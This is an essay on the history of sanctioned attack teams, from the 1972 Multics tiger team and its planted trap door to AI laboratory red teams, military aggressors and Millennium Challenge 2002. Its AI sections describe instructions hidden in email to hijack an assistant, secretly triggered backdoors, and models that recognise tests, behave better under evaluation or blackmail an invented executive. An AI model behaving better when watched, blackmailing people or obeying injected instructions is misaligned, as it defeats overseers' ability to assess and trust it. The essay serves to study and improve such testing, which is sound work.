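# Sanctioned attack teams, from the 1972 Multics evaluation to red teams inside AI laboratories

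## What a sanctioned attack team is, and what it attacks in an AI laboratory

A sanctioned attack team is a group that a system's owner, buyer or regulator authorises to attack the system and report its weaknesses. The system may be a computer network, a submarine fleet, a war plan or an artificial intelligence model. A weakness that the team has demonstrated and reported is called a finding. Armed forces have paid for such work since at least the 1960s and companies since the 1990s. The laboratories that build the most capable AI models now pay for it too.

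These teams go by several overlapping names. A penetration test is a time-limited, authorised attempt to break into a defined system, such as one company's payroll server. "Tiger team" was the 1970s name for a group of experts asked to break a computer system's protections. A red team plays the adversary or otherwise challenges an organisation's plans and systems, and the blue team defends or owns whatever the red team challenges. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the colours come from Cold War military simulations, in which red stood for the enemy and blue for the home side. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the US military's formal use of "red team" to the 1960s, when the enemy was the Soviet Union. The paper also distinguishes penetration testers, who look for weaknesses in a given system, from red teams, which start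 with a particular adversary and work out what that adversary could exploit.

Some official uses of "red team" are much broader. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a Defense Science Board review for the US Department of Defense (DoD), counts devil's advocates and boards of senior advisers as red teams, along with teams that play the enemy, because all of them challenge the organisation that set them up. The teams that attack computers and AI models mostly play the enemy.

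### Shared computers and the malicious user

Early computers ran programs in batches, one after another. A user handed in a stack of punched cards and came back later for the output. Secrets on such a machine were protected largely by locks and guards. *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), a Defense Science Board report produced by a committee under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, describes the traditional principle as isolation, which meant putting the whole system where outsiders could not get at it.

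Time-sharing undid that. A time-shared computer switches between several users' programs so fast that each user, at a separate terminal, hardly notices the others. By 1963 a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could serve 24 people at once. Their programs and data shared its memory, and on a military machine one user might have a top-secret clearance and another none. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) recounts that universities did not worry much about users reading one another's files, but the armed services had to. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency told a computing conference that a secure system had to treat its users' programs as hostile. Around the same time a large defence contractor proposed selling commercial customers time on a mainframe it used for a classified aircraft project, and the Department of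 Defense realised it had no policy for this.

Ware's committee concluded that the technology of the late 1960s could not protect classified information from uncleared users of the same machine. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, counts this among the committee's most influential findings. The alternatives to sharing were clumsy and expensive. According to Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, users at some sites took turns by level of secrecy, and security officers then worried about what the last group had left in memory or on disk. Other sites bought separate computers solely for their most secret work. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), an expert panel's report for the US Air Force, estimated that the panel's development plan might cut the cost of running the service's classified systems by 20 to 40 percent.

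The Air Force badly wanted to share computers, but it had good reason to doubt the ones on sale. Manufacturers had designed their operating systems (the software that runs a computer and keeps its users apart) for customers who made mistakes, and had dismissed the idea that a customer might attack. Anderson's panel called the new danger the malicious user, meaning someone with an ordinary account who writes a program to seize control of the operating system. Keeping outsiders away from the computer does not stop such a user. Operating systems were already too large and complex for a buyer to test every possible case, but a buyer could ask skilled programmers to try to break in. Anderson reported that, as of October 1972, no known tiger team had failed to do so.

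In *US Government Computer Penetration Programs and the Implications for Cyberwar*, Hunt (2012) credits the Department of Defense with driving the development of sophisticated penetration methods through these studies of time-sharing systems. Hunt adds that the United States eventually used such techniques in its own attacks.

### Timeline

- By 1967: RAND researchers carry out penetration studies of early time-sharing systems for the US government.
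- Early 1970s: the US Navy sets up a lasting programme to look for weaknesses that the Soviet Union might exploit in its missile submarines.
- 1972–1974: a tiger team from the Air Force and the research organisation MITRE breaks into Multics, a time-sharing system whose designers had made security a central goal. One of them, Van Vleck, in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*, recalls the attackers handing him his own password on a slip of paper.
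- 1990s: IBM and other firms sell authorised break-ins to companies as "ethical hacking".
- 2003: the Defense Science Board reviews the Pentagon's red teams, and its chairman calls the record of their use "mixed at best".
- 2018: Microsoft officially establishes its AI red team, which grew out of the company's existing red teams.
- 2023: thousands of people sign up to attack eight language models at the hacker conference DEF CON, in a competition that the White House co-hosts.
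- 2026: AI laboratories keep standing teams that attack their own models, mostly out of public view.

### Models, safeguards and release decisions

An AI model is a very large set of numbers that a company adjusts, by training on text, images or other data, until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. A language model takes in a question and produces an answer. Programmers wrote the operating system tested in 1972 line by line, and a patient reader could inspect it. Reading a model's numbers does not show what it will produce for every input, so testers have to try inputs and examine the outputs. The same input can also produce different outputs on different tries.

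Customers mostly use a model inside a product. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account by Microsoft's AI red team, therefore distinguishes models from systems, meaning applications that connect a model to other software. For example, an assistant that summarises email reads text from strangers, so a scammer can hide instructions in a message, hoping the assistant will follow them. That weakness is hard to see in a test of the model alone. Such a test would also miss an outdated component elsewhere in the product, like the one Microsoft's team found in a video-processing application.

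Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from causing harm. Training can make a model decline certain requests. Filters are separate programs that block suspect inputs or outputs. Monitoring how people use the model lets the company spot abuse and, for example, close an account. A team may attack one of these layers or all of them together. A successful attack on one layer does not show that the finished product would fail, because a harmful answer that the model gives in the laboratory with its filters off might be blocked with them on.

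In the release decision, the company chooses whether to offer a model, to whom and with which safeguards. It can launch as planned, restrict the model to a few customers, add safeguards, delay the launch or keep the model in-house. A red team's finding can influence that choice only if it arrives in time. But *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) found that red teaming often takes place after a product is finished and just before its public release, when acting on a serious finding may mean postponing the launch.

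An AI red team attacks AI models or products to find harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. Its work covers security harms that a tiger team would have recognised, such as data theft, and safety harms that would have been new to one, such as hate speech or a bad reply to a user in distress. Much of the safety work consists of typing requests into a model and studying the replies, and CSET reports that some experts consider this closer to stress testing than to breaking into a network. Microsoft's team does both security and safety work. It concentrated on application security in 2021 and then moved increasingly towards safety. By October 2024 it had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products.

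### An ordinary week

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study based on interviews with 22 practitioners, notes that red teaming in industry often happens in proprietary or confidential settings, which limits what researchers can observe directly. Ren and colleagues also relied on interviews, with 17 people in or close to red teaming in China. Their participants were 26 on average, and more than half had less than a year's experience, so work at a large American laboratory may look rather different.

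One safety researcher in that study said he reads up on new techniques and possible threats, meets colleagues to design a test plan and sets up a test environment. Then he runs simulated attacks, analyses the system's responses and sends the relevant departments a report with suggestions for improvement. An engineer who doubles as a red teamer described a team that divides up its app every day, with each member attacking a different part. At a social media company, four people watch over a system that writes comments under users' posts. Each takes a share of a fixed list of keywords, and their discussions rarely go beyond the list.

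Most of these people also propose repairs, which is part of the blue team's work. Of 15 red teamers whom Ren and colleagues asked about automation, 11 had high hopes for it but did not rely on the tools available. Microsoft's team, by contrast, built its own software to generate and score attacks because it had too many products to test by hand. It still calls in specialists for subjects such as medicine, where neither the team nor a second model can reliably judge whether an answer is dangerous.

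A harmless example from Microsoft shows what a test and its report look like. The team wanted to know whether an image generator reproduced stereotypes about men and women. Its members wrote prompts that described people without stating their gender, among them a secretary talking to a boss in a conference room. They sent each prompt to the generator 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues record the case in the fields that the team uses for all its operations, here slightly simplified:

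| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Text-to-image generator |
| Actor | An average user |
| Procedure | Write prompts that leave gender open, such as "a secretary" and "a boss" |
| Weakness | Bias in the model |
| Impact | Images that may reinforce gender stereotypes |

The team needs the 50 repetitions because a single picture of a male boss shows very little. The proportion of such pictures matters, and the team can only estimate it. A conventional security flaw is usually easier to report because another engineer can reproduce it, explain it and judge how serious it is. The team cannot say exactly why the image generator produces the pictures it does, and somebody has to decide what proportion counts as harmful. The "attacker" in this test is also an ordinary customer who means no harm, so the word "attack" applies only loosely. The red team's formal task ends with its report, and Microsoft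 makes the product teams responsible for developing repairs.

### Who the team works for

Honeywell sold Multics, and the Air Force was a customer deciding whether to trust the machine with its secrets. The Air Force benefited from learning what the tiger team found, even if the findings embarrassed Honeywell. Similarly, a commander who sends an aggressor unit, which imitates the enemy, against his own troops would rather see them lose in training than in war. A financial regulator that makes a bank undergo a test attack also has no stake in the bank's sales.

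An AI laboratory's red team usually works for the company that built the model, decides on its release and earns money from it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, described red teaming as testing often done "in collaboration with developers of AI" (quoted by Feffer and colleagues).

Red teams worked for the organisations they challenged before AI companies adopted them. The Defense Science Board defined red teams as something an enterprise sets up to challenge its own plans, and the Navy ran its own submarine programme. But the Navy stood to lose the submarines. If an AI company releases a flawed model, a large part of the harm may fall on users and on people who never chose to use it, while the company bears the cost of a delay. Lawsuits and lost customers make the company bear some of that harm, but not all of it. One outsourced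 tester told Ren and colleagues, "They want the blue team to win," and said that furious leaders had ordered the attacks to stop.

The maker's team also has advantages, because it can test a model months before any customer sees it and can talk to the engineers who built it. The Defense Science Board saw managing a red team as largely a trade-off between independence and interaction, since a team can lose its independence to the bureaucracy around it or become so remote that nobody listens to it. Armed forces, security firms and regulators have spent decades working out who authorizes an attack team, what it may see, whom it reports to and who must act on its findings. They mostly designed these arrangements for teams paid by an organization that wanted to know the worst about a system before relying on it. The arrangements may not all work when the organization paying the team is selling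 the system.

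## What a successful or failed attack proves: the Multics evaluation

The attack on Multics grew out of a disagreement between the Air Force and Honeywell, which had acquired the system along with General Electric's computer division. The Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon wanted one time-shared computer for users at every level of clearance, from none to top secret. In February 1972 an Air Force study named Multics as a candidate, but Honeywell declined an Air Force proposal for research to strengthen it. According to *Thirty Years Later* (2002), by Paul Karger and Roger Schell, the company considered Multics secure enough already. Karger and Schell, then a lieutenant and a major in the Air Force, attacked the system to provide evidence that it was not.

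Schell had worked on Multics for his doctorate at MIT and Karger as an undergraduate, though both had left the team months before anyone considered the attack. The answer mattered financially, since Anderson's panel thought that doing without safely shared computers might be costing the Air Force $100 million a year.

Honeywell had some grounds for its confidence. The developers at MIT kept a list of known security problems, and an early version, *Outstanding security problems in current Multics implementation*, noted that no problem found so far would let a systematic attacker read a file of his choice. But the list included only problems that people had happened to notice, since nobody had yet seriously tried to attack the system. The designers had been more careful in 1965, when they wrote that Multics did not guard against "sustained and intelligently conceived espionage", a line Van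 Vleck quotes in *B2 Security Evaluation*, his history of the system's security.

### Rehearsal, ground rules and cost

Karger and Schell spent less than half of one person's time on the work. Their goal was to find one weakness in the hardware, one in the software and one in the procedures for running the system. For the hardware, they wrote a program that ran in the background on MIT's machine, a General Electric 645, and tested one of its protection mechanisms every minute. The program detected no failing component in 1,100 hours. But while experimenting with the program, they noticed that a design error made the processor skip its access checks for a particular sequence of instructions.

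The software weakness was in an entry point, a place where an ordinary program can call on the operating system for a service, left over from a student's thesis project. Van Vleck recalls that it no longer did anything useful but handled its inputs wrongly. The team used it to make the operating system alter itself, then installed a tool that could read any file and copied the password file. Van Vleck had written the code that scrambled the passwords, and the team needed to try only a few hundred values to unscramble one. Almost the only trace an intruder left on Multics at the time was each file's date of last change, and the team altered those dates too.

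The team first rehearsed its attacks at the Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force laboratory in New York State that had its own 645. The team held privileged accounts on that machine and could make its mistakes in private, so an alert administrator at MIT would have had only one odd event to notice. Karger and Schell think professional attackers would work the same way, and they criticise later intrusion-detection products because evaluators mostly tested them on recorded attacks.

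The team worked under these rules:

- Nobody was to cause real harm to any system under attack.
- The Air Force bought its computer time at MIT and at Honeywell's site in Phoenix, under contracts that gave security testing as the purpose.
- On those two systems the attackers used no privileged accounts.
- They kept their notes and the unscrambled passwords in a safe approved for top-secret papers, and encrypted the attack programs whenever they were not running them.
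- They held back their report until Honeywell and MIT had repaired the weaknesses behind the break-ins it described.

The whole exercise took 257 person-hours, or about six and a half working weeks for one person, and $1,560 of computer time. When another flaw turned up later, the team exploited it in less than five hours, presumably because they already had the tools and experience.

These figures are an upper limit on the cost of breaking into Multics, since the attackers did it for that amount, but there may have been a cheaper way in. The figures also apply to people who already knew the system. A story later spread that the attackers had succeeded only through special access, and Karger and Schell reply that any user at MIT could read the system's source code. That answers the claim about access, but a stranger would still have needed time to learn what the attackers knew. A foreign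 intelligence service would have had that time, so the attackers' head start hardly matters when judging whether Multics could withstand one.

### The trap door that Honeywell shipped

A trap door is a hidden change to a program that lets whoever planted it bypass the protections later. Karger and Schell expected professional spies to plant trap doors rather than hunt for accidental flaws, and they wanted to know whether a manufacturer would catch one before it reached customers.

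The team planted the first trap door in the software for the 645. It opened only with a secret key, so that nobody would trigger it by accident or in routine testing. The 645 was being phased out, and this trap door never reached customers. The team planted the second in the MIT development system for the 645's successor, the Honeywell 6180. They made it harmless, but changing a single instruction would have made it dangerous. Honeywell distributed it with the rest of the operating system, and Karger and Schell found it on the Pentagon's new machine.

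Their report, published in June 1974, contained a brief hint about the trap door, which nobody followed up for about a year. Then, according to Karger and Schell, an intensive security audit at General Motors, which ran Multics in Detroit, turned up an error message that made no sense.

People at General Motors remember it a little differently. In *General Motors Corporation, Detroit MI* (1998), a set of recollections by Henk, Finn and colleagues, one man who was on site says that Honeywell's developers phoned and asked him to try a certain command. The command reported that it had changed a file's protection when it had not. He remembers long discussions with Honeywell about how to tell the other customers and get them a corrected version. Another contributor recalls alarm among the company's managers, although he may be describing a later scare, when the story appeared in print.

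Van Vleck, by contrast, writes in his memoir that nobody ever discovered a back door in a 6180. The people who planted it and the people who had to deal with it are better witnesses on this point. Karger and Schell are not entirely consistent either, because they say they left no trap doors behind, which can be true only of working ones. MIT's staff apparently doubted this claim, and for several years contacted them after unexplained crashes.

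Unlike the break-in, the trap door tested whether anyone would find a defect that the attackers had planted. Honeywell's quality checks missed it, and customers did not find it for about a year. An organisation that finds no defects in its own software usually cannot tell whether the software is clean or its inspectors are poor, and a planted defect helps it find out. But planting this one meant changing a product used by companies that had not agreed to such a test, and the contracts for computer time at MIT and Phoenix did not cover that.

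Customers might try to protect themselves by reading the source code and rebuilding the operating system from it. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to hand over the source for this purpose. But Karger and Schell pointed out in their 1974 report that a trap door could sit in the compiler, the program that turns source code into something the machine can run. Such a compiler could insert the trap door into every new copy of the operating system and of itself, while the source code showed no sign of it. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, built a working version of such a compiler. In 1984 he credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document", and Karger and Schell sent him a copy.

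### Repairs, a stop order and a rating

The attack persuaded Honeywell, the supplier of Multics, to build a set of security enhancements. The main one labelled every file and user with a level of secrecy and stopped information from reaching people without the clearance for it, even if the file's owner wanted to share it. Honeywell made these features standard for all customers.

In 1974, Karger and Schell concluded that nobody could certify Multics as secure, so the Air Force should not open it to users without clearances. But they judged it significantly better than its competitors, and good enough where every user held at least a secret clearance and nobody was likely to attack. The Pentagon centre eventually installed six Multics systems. According to Van Vleck, two of them held information at more than one classification level, and everyone who used the classified systems had a clearance.

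Honeywell announced in a press release that the Air Force had found some problems, that they were all fixed, and that the Air Force now "certified" the security of Multics. Karger and Schell call this inaccurate. A marketing department could easily mistake a list of repaired weaknesses for proof that a system is secure.

The report's main recommendation was to rebuild Multics around a security kernel, a small core that checks every attempt to access data and is simple enough for people to verify. Honeywell, MIT, MITRE and the Air Force began the work together. An August 1976 order to stop the Air Force's computer security research ended the kernel project. Karger and Schell attribute the order to Air Force Systems Command, and Van Vleck to the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

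So the government's formal evaluation in the 1980s covered an enhanced Multics without the kernel. The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, graded products from D up to A1. In September 1985 it gave Multics a B2, two grades below A1.

The rating followed a second attack. Over about three months in 1984, the evaluators listed 106 possible flaws, explored 84 and confirmed 70, according to the National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report Honeywell Multics MR11.0* (1986). Three-quarters of the 70 were of no practical use to an attacker. Olin Sibert, one of the evaluators, had been highly confident that the team would find nothing serious. In Van Vleck's history, he recalls that he wrote an attack the evening after the first day's discussion and demonstrated it the next day. The team eventually found five flaws that would each have let a user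 take over the system.

Honeywell corrected every flaw that mattered, and the B2 rating required only that a system be "relatively resistant to penetration". Marvin Schaefer, who helped write the grading scheme, says that the people who wrote it had expected a B2 Multics to be penetrated more than once. The final report came out in June 1986, the same month Honeywell cancelled Multics.

### Why a failed attack proves less than a successful one

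Karger and Schell wrote in 1974 that a tiger team can show that vulnerabilities exist but cannot prove that none do. Spelled out, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A successful break-in proves that the system had at least one usable weakness. One case is enough.
2. A failed attempt rules out that attempt, on that version of the system, by those people.
3. An operating system allows far more sequences of actions than any team can try, and the team stops when its time or money runs out, whether or not any flaws are left.
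4. So a team that finds nothing has not shown that there is nothing to find. The same goes for a team that finds ten flaws and sees all ten repaired.
5. An enemy needs only one of the remaining flaws, and may have more time than the team did.

The first four steps are hard to dispute. People disagreed about how much the remaining flaws mattered and whether repairs would eventually eliminate them. In *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes*, dated February 1974, Saltzer and Hunt described more than twenty known problems that nobody had yet fully fixed. They called all of them simple slips that programmers could correct without revising any basic assumption of the design. On that view Multics needed only minor repairs, whereas Karger and Schell called for a new core.

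Later evidence partly supports each side. Researchers at MIT searched the most privileged part of the system in 1973 for one type of error, in which a program checks a value and then uses it after a user has had the chance to change it. They found at least eight exploitable cases, which were easy to repair. In 1984 the evaluators looked for the same type of error and found more. They agreed with the MIT developers that none of the flaws were design errors, but an implementation error can give an intruder the same control of the machine.

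The second attack, however, took much more work. Sibert estimates that the evaluators spent one to two person-years looking for flaws, while everything Karger and Schell did took 257 hours. The comparison is rough, because the evaluators searched far more thoroughly and the hardware had changed. Still, it suggests that a decade of improvements, some of them prompted by attacks, had made Multics harder to break into.

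In 2002, Karger and Schell described authorised hacking as "utterly useless" for detecting a trap door with a secret key. In a footnote, they conceded that penetration testing can identify some vulnerabilities for repair, and mentioned that one of them (Karger, who was at IBM) worked in an ethical hacking laboratory. They maintained that a team that finds no vulnerabilities has shown only that it didn't find any.

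That last statement is slightly too strong, because a failed attack is informative to the extent that the team would probably have succeeded against a worse system. When Anderson's panel reported in 1972, no known tiger team had failed. If a capable team had then spent six months on a new system and found no way in, a buyer would have had good reason to think the system better than the rest. How informative a failure is depends on how the team chose its attempts, and in one simple case it can be calculated.

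### Three hundred failed attempts

Suppose a tester tries 300 times to get a harmful answer out of an AI model and fails every time. If the attempts are independent and each has the same unknown chance *p* of success, the probability that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

If *p* were 2%, a clean run of 300 would happen about once in 430 tries, so the tester can largely rule out that value. If *p* were 1%, it would happen 4.9% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 5% gives *p* = 0.99%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* attempts without a success.

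The 95% describes the method, which would produce a run with no failures less than one time in twenty if the true rate were above the limit. It does not mean that this particular model has a 95% probability of being safe. Even a 1% failure rate is large for a popular product. At a million such requests a day, a rate just under the limit would mean nearly 10,000 harmful answers. A model that fails once in a thousand attempts would pass the 300-attempt test 74% of the time. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester would need about three million attempts without a failure.

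This calculation is right for some problems. The background program on MIT's 645 was looking for worn-out components, and no one chooses when a component fails. Its assumptions don't hold for a deliberate attacker, who doesn't choose requests at random. If ten of a million possible requests defeat the model's safeguards, a tester who draws 300 at random has a 99.7% chance of missing all ten. An attacker who finds one of the ten, by skill or by reading about it on a forum, can reuse it and succeed every time. The tester's limit is correct only for requests drawn at random.

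Saltzer and Hunt faced the same difficulty. Several repairs on their list addressed the most common ways that users crashed the system by accident. A log of ordinary use would have shown a great improvement after these repairs, but Saltzer and Hunt noted that a determined attacker could still crash the system on purpose.

Skilled attackers do not choose their attacks at random, so their results are hard to turn into rates. The 1984 evaluators confirmed 70 of the 84 hypotheses they explored, or 83%. But they had started with flaws they thought likely to exist and easy to test, so the 83% depends as much on their judgement as on the security of Multics. Repeated attempts are also not always separate pieces of evidence. If a tester rewords one trick 300 times and an AI model has learned to refuse that trick, the result is closer to a single failed attempt.

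Random testing is practically useless for finding a trap door with a secret trigger. Suppose a trap door opens only for one particular string of eight letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so 300 random guesses have roughly one chance in 700 million of hitting it. Even if the trap door exists, the tester will almost certainly see 300 failures, just as if it didn't, so the result is practically no evidence either way. Choosing the guesses more carefully would not help much, because the string is arbitrary and nothing about the system's ordinary behaviour points to it. The tester needs another method, such as inspecting the program, but large AI models are very hard to inspect.

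### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can behave differently under test even if nobody planted a trigger. Test scenarios often look artificial: the company has an odd name, the incriminating email arrives at just the right moment, and the situation resembles published tests that may have been in the model's training data. If a model recognizes these signs and then behaves better, the tests will understate how often it misbehaves in real use.

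Laboratories report on whether models recognise tests in system cards, the documents published alongside a new model to describe its testing. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the conversations run by an automated auditor. When the researchers suppressed some of the internal activity they associated with recognising artificial scenarios, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (August 2025) included work by the evaluation group Apollo Research, which found that the model sometimes reasoned about the purpose of a test and that doing so had some effect on how often it deceived.

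Researchers often learn from a model's reasoning or replies that it has recognised a test. If the model recognises the test but does not write this down, they may count the test as fair.

Suppose that, in the 300-attempt example, the model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does, but misbehaves in 5% of the cases it takes for real. Only about 30 of the attempts would then be evidence of how it behaves in use, and it would have roughly a one-in-five chance of passing all 300. If it passed, testers who knew that it recognised 90% of tests could correct for this, and would report an upper limit of nearly 10% instead of 1%. If it recognised every test, they could not report a limit.

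These figures are invented, and recognising a test may not change what a model does. The comparison with a trap door also understates what testers can do. A trap door's key is arbitrary, but testers can look for the signs of a test and remove them, for instance by building scenarios from real work. They can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release. These methods don't give certainty, but they are much better than trying to guess an eight-letter key.

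A model's recognition that it is being tested can also make a successful attack harder to interpret. The password on Van Vleck's slip of paper was his real password, so it proved the breach regardless of the test's circumstances. When a model blackmails an invented executive at an invented company, it may have been treating the scenario as fiction. The test shows that the model can produce the behaviour. To find out whether it would do so when it believes the situation is real, the testers have to rerun the scenario in a form the model is less likely to recognize as a test.

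## Aggressors, red teams, blue teams and referees

Karger and Schell attacked Multics to find weaknesses that nobody had listed. Many groups called red teams do other jobs, such as flying like enemy pilots so that others can practise, or arguing against a plan before anyone carries it out. These jobs need different people and produce different evidence, so the claim that a red team tested something means little unless the reader knows which job the team was doing.

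### Aggressors and opposing forces

An aggressor unit imitates a known enemy so that others can train against it. The US Air Force set up its first in the autumn of 1972, after doing badly in air combat over Vietnam. In Airman Magazine's *The Aggressors*, Joel McKee, a former Phantom crewman, says the Air Force lost one fighter for every two enemy planes it shot down in that war. In Korea it had shot down at least ten for each loss.

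The Air Force commissioned a study, called Red Baron, of every air-to-air engagement of the Vietnam War. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Aggressors* (2017), American pilots had practised for long-range missile combat, but the rules often required them to identify a target by eye first. That brought their heavy aircraft close to small, agile Soviet-built MiGs. They had also trained mostly against squadron mates who flew the same aircraft with the same tactics.

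The 64th Aggressor Squadron, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, gave Air Force pilots a professional opponent to train against. It flew the T-38, a small training jet that the Air Force already had, which was hard to see and performed somewhat like a Soviet fighter. The squadron's pilots learned Soviet tactics, including close direction by controllers on the ground, and wore Soviet-style helmets and name badges. A separate, secret unit flew real Soviet-designed fighters, and the aggressors adjusted their flying to match what the Air Force learned from a MiG-21. Red Baron had found that a pilot's life expectancy rose sharply after ten combat missions, so in 1975 the Air Force started Red Flag, a series of large exercises meant to give pilots the experience of those ten missions before they went to war.

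An aggressor squadron measures how well crews cope with one kind of enemy, but someone still has to work out why crews lose. In the 1970s, crews in the new F-15 lost early fights to aggressors in the much cheaper F-5, and Congress considered buying large numbers of F-5s instead. Air Force leaders replied that the F-15 pilots had not yet learned to fight unfamiliar aircraft. The F-15 later won more than 100 victories without a loss, which suggests the leaders were right.

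The aggressors' contribution to that record is harder to judge. Nellis Air Force Base's *64th Aggressor Squadron* calls the Air Force's dominance in recent conflicts the main evidence of the programme's value, but better aircraft and weaker opponents must explain some of it. The Navy's experience is probably better evidence. The Navy opened Top Gun, its own school for dogfighting against dissimilar aircraft, in 1969, and its results improved sharply over the rest of the Vietnam War.

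The Army calls its version an opposing force. At the National Training Center, in the California desert, visiting units fight a resident force that the Army originally modelled on a Soviet motorised regiment. Lasers replace live fire and record who hit whom. A separate Army office, set up in 1999, writes guidance on how opposing forces at the training centres should be composed and behave. Visiting units are judged against tasks and standards from the Army's own doctrine, and the opposing force's job is to make those tasks realistically hard.

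### The Board's three types

In its 2003 review, the Defense Science Board sorted red teams into surrogate adversaries, devil's advocates and sources of independent judgement. The surrogate adversaries include the Air Force's aggressors, the Army's opposing forces, and teams free to invent ways of defeating an American system, including ways no enemy is known to have thought of. The Board cited the Navy's submarine programme as a successful example.

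It would have been better to distinguish imitating a known enemy from looking for unknown weaknesses. An aggressor pilot should fly as the enemy flies, because a clever manoeuvre that no enemy uses would spoil the training. A team looking for unknown weaknesses in a submarine would waste its time if it stuck to what the Soviet navy was known to do. In the rest of this section, "red team" without qualification means a team that looks for weaknesses nobody has named.

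Devil's advocates attack assumptions. The Board's example is a commission on missile threats that Donald Rumsfeld chaired in 1998, before his second term as defence secretary. Its members examined the same data as the intelligence agencies, identified other ways a hostile country might acquire a long-range missile, and reached different conclusions about the threat. A sponsor who dislikes a devil's advocate's argument can go on disagreeing for years, whereas a password that an attack team has obtained is harder to dispute.

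The Board's sources of independent judgement are mostly panels of experienced outsiders who comment on the ideas of whoever appointed them. They may give excellent advice, but they do not necessarily attack anything. All three types challenge the organisation that set them up, but the category is too broad to describe the evidence they produce, since it includes both successful break-ins and advice from retired generals.

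### Attackers who know the design and attackers who don't

The Pentagon's missile defence organisations used red teams for almost two decades before the Board's review, and they tried two opposite arrangements.

Some of their teams hardly spoke to the people designing the defences. These teams worked out and described the decoys and other devices an enemy might add to its missiles. The agency used these descriptions to evaluate the system but designed it against threats drawn from intelligence reports, so the red teams' work had little effect on the programme.

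Other teams continuously exchanged details with the designers. They studied what the system could do and what its designers assumed about the enemy, then looked for ways to exploit both. The Board had the impression that this arrangement had been hard to achieve and sustain, despite good intentions.

For one long-running project, the agency recruited an especially isolated team of about half a dozen young officers and civil servants at a time. Most had recent engineering degrees and no background in missile defence, and they received no classified information about the system. They designed countermeasures using commercial electronics and standard machine tools, and often built them. Several worked well enough to demonstrate in flight tests. Another isolated team consisted entirely of British citizens, who tried to learn as much as they could from unclassified American sources and anything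 available abroad.

A team like this helps show whether an enemy with modest means could defeat the system. Its success can't be put down to inside knowledge, but if it fails, the designers have learned little about how the system would fare against an enemy with a good spy. A team that has the design can find deeper faults in less time, but its success is weaker evidence of how likely an outsider is to find them. Even so, the Board could not tell whether the young engineers' successes had much effect on the missile defence programme.

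### Blue, purple and white

"Blue team" usually means the defenders. In some US military usage, it means cooperative outside inspectors who help the defenders find their weaknesses. *The Cyber Operations Readiness Triad (CORT)* (2001), a National Security Agency paper printed in an annex to a Defense Science Board report, describes this second job as "vulnerability evaluation". The evaluators looked for every weakness they could find, including those that no particular enemy would use, and helped the owner deal with them. The agency's red team, by contrast, attacked as an enemy would, sometimes without notice. Its exercises measured how well an organisation protected its systems, detected the attack, responded and recovered.

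An inspection with the owner's help normally finds more flaws per day of work than a surprise attack, because the testers don't have to hide, but it cannot show whether the night shift would have noticed an intruder. An organisation that has never been inspected would probably waste its money on a surprise attack, since the attackers will get in through a flaw that a checklist would have caught.

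*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes purple teaming as collaboration between red and blue teams to identify vulnerabilities and improve the response. The attackers might carry out one step of an attack, ask the defenders what they saw, and repeat the step after the defenders have adjusted an alarm. The defenders learn faster this way than from a report delivered weeks later. But once they know the attack is coming, the exercise no longer measures whether they would have spotted it without warning.

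The white team referees the exercise. It sets the limits, knows what both sides are doing, rules on disputed results and can stop the exercise. The missile defence agency's director also used a prominent white team to get the red and blue teams to talk to each other.

A war game that the Japanese navy held in May 1942, before the Battle of Midway, shows the danger of overruling the referees. According to the Defense Science Board, Rear Admiral Ugaki presided over the game and set aside the referees' rulings when they went against the Japanese side. During the game, someone asked how the carrier force would react if an enemy carrier group appeared on its flank. The answer was vague, and nobody made a plan. In the real battle, American carriers appeared on the flank, and Japan lost badly.

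### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, US Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the armed services to fight together, ran an exercise called Millennium Challenge. According to the Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, more than 13,500 troops took part at 25 locations, alongside computer-simulated forces. The National Security Archive (2024) puts the cost at $250 million. The Command wanted to test "rapid decisive operations", a concept it had been developing for winning quickly through superior information and coordinated military, diplomatic and economic pressure. The scenario, set in 2007, sent an American force (Blue) against a rogue commander on the Persian Gulf (Red).

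Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the rogue commander. His report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), remained secret until the Pentagon released part of it in 2024, eleven years after a researcher asked for it.

Van Riper concluded from Blue's ultimatums and ship movements that an attack was coming, and he struck first with ships, aircraft and missiles. A retired naval officer with 30 years in surface warfare assessed the simulation's results and thought Blue's losses included major warships and four amphibious ships. The control group, which refereed the event, ruled that only four ships had been destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that the referees had worked backwards from the number of ships Blue needed to carry on. When someone noticed that the simulation had wrongly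 stopped some of Blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles, the naval officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile, which saved one ship.

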